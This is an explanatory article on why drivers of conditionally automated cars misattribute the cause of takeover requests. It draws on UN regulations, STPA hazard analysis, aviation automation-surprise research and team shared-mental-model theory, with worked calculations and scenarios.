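# When drivers misread why an automated car hands back control

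## Why a car hands back control, and what the driver has to work out

Some cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on certain roads and in certain conditions. When such a car reaches one of its limits, it alerts the driver with a sound and a symbol, and the driver has to take the wheel. The alert often gives no reason, so drivers who have been reading or watching a film must look up and work out what has changed, and they sometimes get it wrong.

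Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 110 km/h while its driver answers an email. About 300 metres before her exit, the car detects a van that has broken down across the start of the exit lane. A chime sounds and a picture of two hands on a steering wheel lights up. She looks up, sees the exit sign and assumes the alert means that the automated part of the journey is over. She grips the wheel, indicates and steers for the exit lane at almost full speed. Her guess is reasonable, since some cars issue the same alert for an exit, but it sends her towards the van. This is a misattribution, which means acting on a cause other than the real one.

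### Levels, limits and requests

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. In Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to step in. This also applies to newer hands-free versions, which the industry calls "Level 2+". In Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must respond to a takeover request from the car. UN Regulation 171 similarly allows the driver to disengage only if the system can handle, without the driver's help, every situation reasonably expected within its limits.

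Those limits are the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is built to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for motorway traffic jams and one for a single neighbourhood in good weather. A takeover request is the signal that the driver must resume driving. Regulators also call it a transition demand, and SAE calls it a request to intervene. SAE's definition of Level 3, reproduced in FAME's *Level 3* (2025), assumes a person who is receptive to these requests, notices relevant failures elsewhere in the vehicle, and "will respond appropriately". The appropriate response depends on what is wrong, but the definition does not specify how the driver should find that out.

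A handover is the transfer of control from car to driver, from the request until the driver is driving stably. In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and found "takeover" and "handover" used interchangeably, for the driver's part alone, and for transitions in general. They recommend using "takeover" for what the driver does and "handover" for what the automation does in parallel.

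### What sets off a takeover request

The fullest official list of causes is in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the conditions for approving Automated Lane Keeping Systems, a kind of Level 3 system for motorways and similar roads. It separates a "planned event", which the system can know about in advance, from an "unplanned event", which it cannot. It also lists failures and problems with the driver. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues add tunnels, merges and night-time to the conditions outside such systems' domain.

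| Cause | When the request comes | What the driver may see on looking up |
|---|---|---|
| Planned end of the domain, such as a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds | A sign or a junction, or nothing if the limit exists only on a map |
| Bad weather | On detection | Rain, fog or snow |
| Missing lane markings | On detection | Bare road surface, for a driver who checks it |
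| Road works | On detection | Cones and signs |
| Fallen load or other obstacle, or an approaching emergency vehicle | On detection | The hazard itself, unless traffic hides it |
| Sensor or software fault | Immediately on detection | Nothing outside the car |
| Driver out of the seat, unbelted or inattentive | After one second out of the seat; on unbuckling; after at most 15 seconds of warnings for inattention | Nothing outside the car |
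| Driver presses a pedal or switches on the indicator | As soon as the input passes a threshold | Nothing outside the car |

Several of these causes are not visible on the road. A driver who looks up after a sensor fault sees an ordinary motorway, where there is nearly always something else to blame, such as an exit, a lorry or drizzle. Faults also vary. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a hazard analysis that found 87 potentially unsafe control actions for a lane-keeping system of this type, with causes that included software faults, sensor limitations and drivers' overreliance.

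Motorway exits are also awkward, because not every system issues a request before them. The regulation names an exit as its example of a planned event, so a driver may learn to expect a request there. In the road study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, however, the simulated system followed the main carriageway, and drivers had to remember to take over for the exit without a request. Whether a request near an exit is strong or poor evidence of a routine cause therefore depends on the car.

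United Nations rules require an on-board recorder to log the cause of each takeover request under one of eight headings, including planned event, unplanned event, system failure and driver unavailability. The instruction to the driver must include a picture of hands and a steering control, but explanatory text is optional. A manufacturer can therefore use the same picture for an exit, a snowstorm and a failed sensor. Even if the car showed the logged heading, the driver would learn little about the cause, because "unplanned event" covers both rain and a load lying in the road.

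### The steps of a handover

A driver who has been looking away goes through roughly these steps, though some overlap.

1. The driver notices the signal. A Level 3 car approved under Regulation 157 must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and must escalate the warning within four seconds.
2. The driver looks up. The car must cut off any film or game on its own displays at this point, but it has no such power over a phone or a book.
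3. The driver looks for the cause, on the road ahead, in the mirrors and on the instruments.
4. The driver chooses an action, such as braking, changing lane or simply carrying on.
5. The driver steers or brakes.
6. The driver regains stable control, which can take some time after the automation has switched off.

The schemes that Maggi and colleagues compare mostly mark this sequence by observable events, such as a glance, hands on the wheel or the first movement of a control. Working out the cause is not observable in this way, and the usual measure of a handover, takeover time, does not capture it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. Their review of 100 articles shows that it varies widely. In one collection of 520 cases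 from the literature, the study averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. The distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, so a car designed around the mean would give some drivers too little time.

Getting physically ready to take over, for instance by putting hands back on the wheel, is close to a reflex. Liang and colleagues report that the time this takes changes little from one situation to another. Understanding the situation can take much longer. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite road research in which drivers' attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of normal manual driving.

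The international standard on the subject, as Maggi and colleagues set it out, divides the available time in a way that shows the cost of a wrong guess. The time budget runs from the request to the system's limit. Intervention time is what the driver then needs to deal with the situation by a suitable manoeuvre, and whatever is left over is the remaining action time:

remaining action time = time budget − (takeover time + intervention time)

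At 110 km/h, the van in the illustration is about ten seconds away. If the driver touches the controls after 2.7 seconds, she has 7.3 seconds left to respond to it. If she spends four of those seconds lining up for the exit before she sees the van, she has 3.3 seconds left, or about 100 metres. Her takeover time is 2.7 seconds in both cases, so researchers who recorded only that time would rate the two responses equally.

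In this sequence, the third step goes wrong, and the mistake carries into the later ones. She noticed the alert and looked up, and her steering may have been smooth, but she chose an action suited to an exit. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also argue that the reason for a request determines what the driver should attend to next, which may be avoiding a hazard or just keeping in lane. They therefore propose that driving examiners check whether a candidate at least searches for the reason.

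Responding quickly to the wrong cause can even remove some protection. While a request to take over is running, a car that meets the United Nations rules must keep driving, though it may slow down. If nobody responds, it starts to bring itself to a stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began, except in a severe failure. A hazard may be less than ten seconds away. The minimum forward sensor range for a system approved for 130 km/h is 150 metres, which a car at that speed covers in about four seconds, so the system may have to brake for an obstacle before the driver is ready. Once the driver takes hold of the wheel and the car confirms that he or she is attentive, the system can switch off. The car may accept a gaze towards the road or the mirrors as confirmation, so a driver searching for an exit sign would pass. Automatic emergency braking stays available as a last defence.

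Researchers have not settled how much warning drivers need. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, note earlier studies suggesting that about seven seconds may allow a safe response. They find no universally accepted threshold, however, and expect drivers to need more than ten seconds when an obstacle appears suddenly or another task absorbs them. Liang and colleagues point out that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, and so misjudge why the car made it.

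### Knowing the system and reading the moment

A driver draws on two kinds of knowledge to find the cause. A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system behaves, what it can do and where it fails. Drivers build it up over weeks or years and carry it from one journey to the next. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in the present scene, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Hua and colleagues use situation awareness both to measure how well a takeover goes and to explain why some go badly.

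A driver can have an accurate mental model of the system but poor situation awareness, or the reverse. Suppose worn lane markings trigger a request to take over just before an exit. One driver knows that the system needs lane markings but doesn't notice when he looks up that they have worn away, so he blames the exit. Another driver sees that the markings are gone but believes the car steers by satellite navigation alone, so she also blames the exit. The first driver needs something to direct his eyes to the relevant part of the road, while the second needs to learn how the system works.

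An alert can supply some of the missing information. A trigger cue names the cause in a few words or a symbol, such as "sharp curve". A reason explanation tells the driver why the system can't handle that cause, for example by giving the visibility below which it cannot detect lanes. Some researchers describe the aim as a shared mental model. The term comes from the study of human teams, where it means that members understand the task and situation in compatible ways, which lets them predict each other's actions.

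### Two neighbouring problems

Mode confusion, which is easily mistaken for misattribution, is a false belief about which mode the car is in, typically that the automation is on when it is off. A driver who briefly takes the wheel, then lets go and wrongly assumes that the car has resumed steering has made this mistake, even if he understood why the car asked him to take over. Regulation 157 guards against one version of it by forbidding the system, when it switches off, to change automatically to a lesser function that still steers or controls speed. Hua and colleagues list mode confusion among the sources of foreseeable misuse of Level 3 systems, alongside overtrust and poor situation awareness.

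In a silent failure, the automation can no longer handle the situation but gives no warning, so there is no request whose cause the driver could misread. Regulations require a Level 3 system to detect every situation in which it needs to hand back control, so a silent failure means that it has failed to detect one. In Level 2, the driver is supposed to catch such failures by watching the road constantly.

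The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Better wording in the alert might help a driver who misreads why the car handed back control. It would do little for a driver who has misjudged which mode the car is in, and nothing where no alert appears. Crash reports and surveys that attribute all these events to drivers who "misunderstood the automation" cannot show which remedy would have helped.

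### Level 3 on the market in late 2026

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it, but few cars have used it. When Hua and colleagues wrote in August 2025, only Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW had put Level 3 systems on sale. *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht*, a German news agency survey in the Pforzheimer-Zeitung of 17 November 2026, reports that Mercedes has since stopped offering Level 3 on the revised S-Class and that BMW dropped it when it updated the 7 Series.

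The reasons were largely commercial. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), these systems cost €6,000 to €7,000. Until recently they worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved German motorways, and they regularly switched themselves off. Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025. In the United States, the Mercedes system ran only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. In the same article, a company spokesperson describes a pause and expects a more useful system within two or three years. Meanwhile, Mercedes is about to introduce hands-free Level 2 driving at up to 130 km/h in Germany and the United States, which leaves the driver responsible for watching the road.

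China, by contrast, gave its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025, and Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) reports that a second batch is under way. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* reports that the first two models are limited to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing for a Changan saloon, and 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing for a BAIC saloon. China has also published its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

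More automated systems are planned. General Motors plans to introduce "eyes-off" driving on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and later on other large SUVs and pickups, though Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) gives no date for the wider rollout. Volkswagen aims to have its Level 3 technology ready for China by 2027. The Chinese maker BYD obtained permission in early December 2026 for Level 3 road tests at 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). That is twice the speed limit Regulation 157 originally set for such cars. At 120 km/h, a car travels another 33 metres for each second the driver spends on the wrong explanation.

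## How drivers arrive at the wrong cause

A driver who looks up after a takeover request must infer its cause from the alert, the view of the road and some memory of earlier requests. Long before Level 3 cars went on sale, engineers and psychologists had worked out how such inferences go wrong, mostly by studying aircraft and chemical plants. They put little of the blame on carelessness, because the operators in their cases had usually acted sensibly given what they believed was happening.

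### Acting on a false picture

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a loop between a controller, which may be a person or a computer, and the process it controls. The controller receives feedback and sends commands based on its process model, which represents the current state of the process. An accident can follow when the model doesn't match the real state, even if every component works as designed. Leveson calls a person's process model a mental model. This is broader than the usual meaning in car research, because it includes beliefs about the present moment as well as lasting knowledge of how a system works.

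In a handover, the driver becomes the controller of the car. Her process model includes a belief about why the automation is handing back control, and she gets feedback from the alert, the instruments and the road.

Leveson's method for finding hazards before an accident happens is systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work backwards to explain why a controller might give each one. The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson wrote with John Thomas, sorts unsafe commands into four types:

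- The controller fails to give a command that the situation requires.
- The controller gives a command that creates a hazard.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or goes on too long.

A driver can, for instance, fail to brake, steer for a blocked exit, brake after a bend has begun, or let go of the wheel after two seconds.

The handbook tells analysts to keep an unsafe command separate from the belief behind it. For the driver who mistook a warning about a broken-down van for a motorway exit alert, the unsafe command is steering into the exit lane at speed while the van blocks it. Her belief that the alert was for the exit is one possible cause. Another driver might steer the same way because he saw the van but thought it was moving. An alert that gave the reason for the handover could help the first driver but might not help the second.

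The handbook also gives four ways a controller's model can come to differ from reality, all of which could occur in a handover.

| How the model goes wrong | What it could look like in a handover |
|---|---|
| The controller receives incorrect feedback | The display blames fog when a sensor has failed |
| The controller receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it | The driver hears the chime and takes it for an exit alert |
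| Feedback arrives late or never | The driver is wearing headphones and notices only the escalated warning |
| The necessary feedback does not exist | The car uses the same chime and symbol for every cause |

United Nations rules allow an automated car to hand back control without telling the driver why. The driver then has to guess the cause, so what looks like her mistake may have started with an omission in the car's design.

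Computers can make the same kind of error. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft has just landed and its anti-skid system is working, which can make the wheel-speed signal drop briefly to zero. The automatic brake controller then registers the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake. The signal is correct, but the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguishes slips, in which people do something they didn't intend, from mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. Misattribution is a mistake in this sense, even if the driver steers smoothly. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) draw on Norman's work to describe people whose actions suit their own analysis of a situation but not the situation itself. They are discussing mode errors, but the description fits misattribution equally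 well.

### What STPA found in lane-keeping systems

Engineers have applied STPA to automated steering for about a decade. Mahajan, Bradley and Pasricha (2017) chose it for *Application of systems theoretic process analysis to a lane keeping assist system* because traditional methods were not designed to find hazards that arise from interactions between parts of a system. A study for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, combined STPA with two older methods to examine a generic lane-centring system, which steers continuously to keep a car in its lane, and derived five safety goals for the whole vehicle. Its appendices also sort 12 complaints from owners by STPA's types of unsafe command. These complaints illustrate the types, but there are far too few to show how common each one is.

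The analysis closest to Level 3 driving is an STPA study by Elizebeth, Khastgir and Jennings (2025), which Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite for its 87 potentially unsafe control actions. These are commands that could be dangerous in some context. The count doesn't measure how often anything goes wrong, and it depends partly on how finely the analysts divide up the commands, so it is a poor basis for comparing systems.

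Monkhouse and Ward (2024), in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, point out that a driver and a lane-keeping system may both be steering at once, so analysts need to model the driver differently in the control diagram. The same difficulty could arise in a handover if the driver takes hold of the wheel before the automation stops steering. Both would then briefly control the car, and they might be responding to different things.

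STPA has had few fair tests against older methods. Leveson, who devised it and so has a stake in the result, describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant. An expert team using HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation, recommended 436 actions. The team still missed a requirement to cut off a gas supply valve, and that omission contributed to a later hydrogen fire. Even a perfect hazard analysis could only establish where misreading an alert would be dangerous, so researchers would still need to observe people to find out whether they actually misread alerts.

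### Poor feedback and automation surprise

The best early observations come from aviation. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that many accidents blamed on too much automation were caused by automation that gave its operators too little feedback. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it could do no more. By then the crew had no time to work out the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered control.

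Norman's other example of a silent autopilot is a fuel leak at 35,000 feet. The autopilot held the aircraft level although one side had become about 2,000 pounds heavier than the other. It did this by turning the control wheel to the right, in full view of both pilots, but neither noticed until the flight engineer reported an odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator. The flight engineer there did not notice the wheel's position, even though he had read the accident report.

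This affects what a car's alert needs to do. A cue can be in plain sight and still go unnoticed, as worn lane markings might when a driver looks up from an email. Norman thought designers neglected feedback because the automation can work without it. He wanted feedback more like that of a good co-pilot, who would mention that he kept having to correct the steering and wondered why. He didn't think more alarms would solve the problem, since crews already had too many, each set off by a single threshold. He acknowledged in 1989 that nobody knew how to build the kind of feedback he wanted.

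In a later essay about cars, Norman added that automation is most dangerous when it handles most of the task, because people who supervise it for hundreds or thousands of hours become complacent.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies of airline pilots. They call it an "automation surprise" when the automation does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they did expect. These surprises begin when what the crew thinks the system is doing, or is about to do, differs from what it is set up to do. They are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour.

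The car initiates a takeover request, the driver may know little about the car's limits, and the alert may not give a reason. Woods and Sarter found that people tend to need more information as a situation becomes more unusual or urgent. A vague alert therefore gives the driver extra work at a bad time.

Pilots generally discovered their misunderstanding when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where they expected it to level off. Displays seldom alerted them, and by the time they noticed, they might have little time to recover. A takeover request should help because it alerts the driver before the car reaches its limit, but it doesn't always prevent the surprise. In the van example, the request came just where the driver expected an exit alert, so she wasn't surprised until she saw the van. If researchers asked drivers only whether a request had surprised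 them, they would miss cases like hers.

Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* identifies two main causes, inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the state of the automation, and argues that they need different remedies. Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness allows a further distinction because it divides awareness into three successive levels: perception, understanding and anticipation. A misattribution can start at the first level, if the driver never sees the van, or at the second, if she sees it but doesn't connect it with the request. Eye-tracking can help researchers detect the first problem but will often miss the second.

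### Five patterns of misreading

These accounts suggest five ways in which a driver might misread what the car is doing.

| Pattern | Example | Possible wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| The driver picks the wrong one of several visible causes | A sharp bend triggers the request while thin fog is also in view | Concentrates on seeing through the fog and enters the bend too fast |
| The driver assumes a routine cause when there is a fault | A radar sensor fails shortly before an exit | Takes the exit, then tries to switch the automation back on |
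| The driver takes the request for an attention reminder | Lane markings are about to end | Touches the wheel and goes back to reading |
| The driver assumes a hazard when the cause is routine | The approved stretch of road ends as a motorcyclist passes | Brakes hard in front of other traffic |
| The driver takes silence to mean that the car is coping | The car starts to drift out of its lane without an alert | Watches and waits |

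In the last pattern, the driver experiences a failure with no alert. This isn't strictly a misattribution, but it belongs with the others because the driver again draws a conclusion from the alerts, in this case from their absence.

The fog and the bend are the two causes that Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used in their simulator experiment in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*. They suggest that a driver who sees both may hesitate over whether to steer or brake first. In the road study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, professional driving assessors thought aloud in a car that a hidden person was driving. One received a request when little was happening around him, wondered whether he had missed something, and suggested that the system might be reacting to a motorcyclist. Another could see nothing wrong and decided that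 the traffic lights were probably the cause.

These remarks may not be errors. The experimenters could issue a request because of a motorcycle or at random, and the published account doesn't match the remarks to the actual triggers. The study therefore documents that drivers look for a visible cause, but it can't establish that these two chose the wrong one. The remark about the motorcyclist is the closest the study comes to showing a driver assume a hazard when the cause is routine. If that request was random, the assessor saw a threat where there was none, but this is an inference.

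A third assessor tried to reason from the system's limits. He knew that it worked only up to 60 km/h and saw that the car was going more slowly than that, so he ruled out speed, but he still had no explanation.

The clearest case of people assuming a routine cause comes from a chemical plant. In 2014, operators at Shell's plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, were restarting a reactor after maintenance. Leveson recounts that they expected alarms and pressure fluctuations during a restart, so they treated them as normal. They also thought the reactor was warming up too slowly, and they added heat. Their displays didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. Both the operators and the designers believed that the liquid being heated could not react with the catalyst, but it did, and the reactor exploded. A driver who receives a request because of a sensor fault just before an exit is in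 a similar position, because the alarm has a familiar meaning and arrives when that meaning is plausible. Drivers may make the same error, but that is an inference from this case.

There is less evidence that drivers mistake a takeover request for an attention reminder. One assessor said that a red alert made him look for the cause at once and ask "What am I doing wrong?" This suggests that drivers sometimes look for the explanation in their own behaviour, as many cars do warn inattentive drivers. The following scenario is inferred from how the systems work. A driver who thinks the car is reminding her to pay attention holds the wheel and glances at the road, which may be enough for a Level 3 car to switch the automation off. If she misses the signal that it has done so, she may go back to her email, unaware that the car is no longer steering itself (mode confusion).

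Aviation provides good evidence that people take silence to mean that all is well, as the crews of the 747 and the leaking aircraft did. Norman also describes a case that involved no automation, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft approaching an airport on Cape Cod. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer called out the required warnings and got no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

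The absence of a warning is reassuring only if the car would have warned the driver of a problem. A Level 2 car may give no warning when it misjudges a bend or fails to detect an obstacle, and in some test-track studies drivers have crashed while watching the hazard. For *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers recorded how two production systems, VW Travel Assist and Tesla Autopilot, behaved on a winding country road. They used the recordings to program a simulated car that drifted into the oncoming lane on a bend.

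### Why a reasonable guess can be wrong

Even a driver who reasons well will sometimes choose the wrong cause. A worked example with invented figures makes this easier to see. Suppose that 95% of a driver's past requests had routine causes and 5% signalled a hazard. Suppose also that when she looks up, she can see an innocent-looking explanation, such as an exit sign, in 80% of the routine cases and 30% of the hazardous ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once some evidence has come in, then yields:

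P(hazard | innocent-looking view) = (0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.02

The chance of a hazard is about 2%, down from 5% before she looked. Suppose the car also sounds a distinct tone in 90% of hazards and 5% of routine cases. If the tone and the view are independent for each type of cause, hearing the tone raises the chance of a hazard to about 26%. The table gives the same calculation for 10,000 requests.

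| Requests (invented figures) | Routine | Hazard | Chance of a hazard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All requests | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| Innocent-looking cause in view | 7,600 | 150 | 2% |
| Innocent-looking cause in view and distinct tone | 380 | 135 | 26% |

Without the tone, a driver who assumes a routine cause whenever she sees an innocent explanation will be right 98% of the time, because hazards are rare. But she will misread 150 of the 500 hazards (30%), where mistakes matter most.

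She might not discover her mistake for a long time. On these figures, hazards with an innocent-looking explanation cause only 1.5% of requests. Nearly half of all drivers would get through their first 50 requests without meeting one, and would have good reason to trust the rule.

What she should do depends on how bad each error would be as well as on the probability of a hazard. Slowing down for a routine request may delay her by a few seconds, while treating a hazard as routine may cause a crash. At a 2% chance of a hazard, caution is worthwhile if missing the hazard is more than about 51 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution. With the tone, the threshold drops to about three times. A driver may therefore need to be cautious even when she correctly thinks the cause is probably routine.

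The tone helps a great deal here because the example assumes that it is independent of the view. In a real car it might not be, since a lorry that hides a hazard from the driver may also hide it from the camera. If the tone sounded for only half of the hazards that come with an innocent-looking view, and still for 5% of routine cases, hearing it would raise the chance of a hazard to about 16%.

Real drivers don't keep such tallies, and their sense of what usually causes a request will be rougher than the example assumes. Errors occur in the example even with this more accurate knowledge.

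### What hesitation costs on the road

Matsuo and colleagues simulated an automated car that drives at 80 km/h and can't handle bends with a radius below 230 metres, the minimum that Japanese road-design rules allow for that speed. At 80 km/h, the car travels about 22 metres for every second the driver spends deciding between explanations for the handover.

Suppose the road ahead has a bend with a radius of 180 metres. The sideways acceleration needed to follow it is the square of the speed divided by the radius:

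a = v² ÷ r = (22.2 m/s)² ÷ 180 m ≈ 2.7 m/s²

This acceleration is a little over a quarter of that due to gravity, and 28% more than a 230-metre bend requires at the same speed. Tyres can normally supply it on a dry road, but probably not on ice. A driver who expects the bend can steer through it, but one who is still peering into the fog may steer too late.

If the automation has switched off and the driver holds the wheel straight on the 180-metre bend, the car starts to leave its lane after about 17 metres, or 0.8 seconds. This assumes the car is 1.8 metres wide and centred in a 3.5-metre lane, with 0.85 metres to spare on each side.

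The same arithmetic shows how long a driver can hesitate. The simulated car issues its request ten seconds, or about 222 metres, before it reaches its limit. If the driver slows to 71 km/h, the bend will require no more sideways acceleration than a 230-metre bend does at 80 km/h. Slowing down this much takes 1.3 seconds with moderate braking of 2 m/s². If she first touches the controls after 2.7 seconds, she still has about six seconds to spare, so a brief hesitation does no harm. However, Matsuo and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may need about ten seconds to respond, which would use up all the available time, and another 25 to 30 seconds to regain stable control.

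### When the wrong cause does no harm

However, it may matter little whether drivers can identify the cause, because the same action is often right for several causes. A driver who blames the fog and slows to 71 km/h has also prepared for the bend without knowing it was there. Slowing down and looking around may be a good response to almost any request.

The objection is right about many cases, and it suggests that teaching drivers one cautious first response could prevent some harm without improving their understanding. But the objection applies less well to the other patterns. A driver who mistakes a takeover request for an attention reminder may not slow down, because she doesn't think she is driving. A driver who mistakes the van alert for an exit alert may slow down a little but still steer towards the van.

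Slowing down too sharply can also be dangerous. Suppose a driver wrongly assumes there is a hazard and brakes hard at 80 km/h, with another car one second behind. If the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react, he will travel 33 metres before he starts to brake. The gap was only 22 metres, so even if he brakes as hard as she does, he will hit her car before both have stopped.

A harmless misreading may also leave the driver with a false belief about the car. Someone who slowed for the fog may conclude that the system can handle sharp bends but not thin fog, and may approach the next bend on a clear day without concern. Kim and colleagues observed something similar in a road study with 16 drivers, three of whom accidentally switched off the Level 2 assistance by pressing a pedal, six times in total. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." This was roughly correct,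 but too vague to tell the driver what to avoid. Kim and colleagues suggest that drivers who don't understand the cause of an error may keep repeating it.

The objection also affects how researchers should test for harm. If every cause in an experiment calls for braking, drivers who misread the cause will perform as well as those who get it right, so understanding will appear to make no difference. A fair test needs causes that look alike to the driver but require different actions.

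## Shared mental models and handovers between people

When people take over a job from a colleague, they can usually ask what is going on and why. Researchers have studied these handovers for decades in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, and some have applied their findings to cars.

### What team members need to have in common

Lim and Klein (2006) trace the idea of a shared mental model to 1990 work by Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, who built on earlier research into individuals' mental models. They wanted to explain how good teams coordinate quickly with little discussion. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, suggest that team members need shared knowledge of the task, the team's goals, their teammates and their teammates' roles.

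Some of the evidence is old and indirect. In 1952, Hemphill and Rush tested how well each member of a B-29 bomber crew knew the duties of seven others. Crews with higher scores also received better performance ratings. That fits the theory, but the better crews may simply have been more able or more experienced. Stout and colleagues acknowledged that very few studies had measured shared mental models directly and linked them to performance.

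Two people can share a mental model without knowing all the same things. Stout and colleagues give the example of a fighter pilot and the officer who operates the radar. The pilot probably doesn't need to understand the radar in detail, but should know when it can't supply crucial information. Similarly, a driver doesn't need to know how a car's camera finds lane markings, only that the car needs them. Drivers mostly learn this before a journey, so the theory emphasizes teaching. Drivers who have already learned what a two-word alert implies don't need a longer one.

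### When each side assumes the other knows

A driver can't work out what has just happened from prior knowledge. To understand it, she and the car need something closer to common ground, which Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, treat it as a process in which people working together keep losing common ground as events move on and have to keep checking and repairing it.

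Klein and colleagues describe a typical way this fails. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other doesn't realise there is anything to ask about, and the first takes the lack of questions as confirmation.

They illustrate it with a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and, with the captain's agreement, arranged a new route with air traffic control. The next control centre rejected the change and put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controllers there knew about the storms, but they lacked complete weather information. The aircraft circled behind the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through the weather to land. The second centre's controllers had the new route but not the reason for it, so they could not tell that it was meant to avoid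 the storms.

In another of their examples, a crew in a flight simulator suspected either a fuel leak in one wing or a faulty gauge. A leak would have made the aircraft harder to keep level, so the captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. He answered "No", meaning that he was managing to keep it level. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. The first officer's honest answer to a direct question had hidden a growing problem, in the same way that Norman's autopilots did.

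Klein and colleagues use the psychologist Herbert Clark's "ladder" to describe what a message has to achieve. The recipient must attend to it, perceive its content, understand it and act on it. Someone who acts on a message has usually understood it, so the sender can normally infer understanding from the action. A takeover request is an exception. A driver grips the wheel and looks ahead whether she expects an exit or a broken-down van, so her action shows that she knows she must drive, but little about why she thinks so.

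Klein and colleagues doubt that asking people to report back what they have understood would generally prevent misunderstandings, since people tend to report back only when they are unsure. They think senders do better to explain their purpose at the start.

### Different pictures that fit together

Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, question whether team members should aim for the same understanding of a situation. They treat situation awareness as a property of a whole system of people and equipment, whose parts hold different but compatible pieces of that awareness. In their example of a fire crew, a gas analyser measures toxic fumes, and a firefighter reads the meter and decides to leave the building. The commander, who never reads the meter, sees him pause in the doorway and recalls the rest of the crew.

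This works because the commander can interpret the pause. Stanton and colleagues accept that such unspoken signals may cause trouble for people who don't know the local customs. A driver who hears a chime in an unfamiliar hire car is in the same position.

The theories are more alike than their names suggest. In *State-of-Science*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues criticise models of team awareness that require identical awareness wherever members' tasks overlap. But the fighter pilot who can ignore the workings of the radar already has a different picture from his colleague's. The clearer disagreement is about whether to examine, after a failure, one person's thinking, the exchange between two parties or the whole system.

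None of these theories was written with the van in mind, so the applications in this table are inferences.

| Theory | What the driver needs | Van blocking the exit lane | Failed sensor near an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mental model | Advance knowledge of what the car can't handle | She has learned that one alert can mean an exit or an obstacle | She has learned that a fault may leave nothing to see |
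| Common ground | The present reason, with a check that she has taken it in | The car names the van, and warns again if she steers towards it | The car reports a fault and asks her to acknowledge it |
| Distributed situation awareness | The part of the picture that her next action depends on | The van's position | The fact that she must keep driving, without the name of the sensor |

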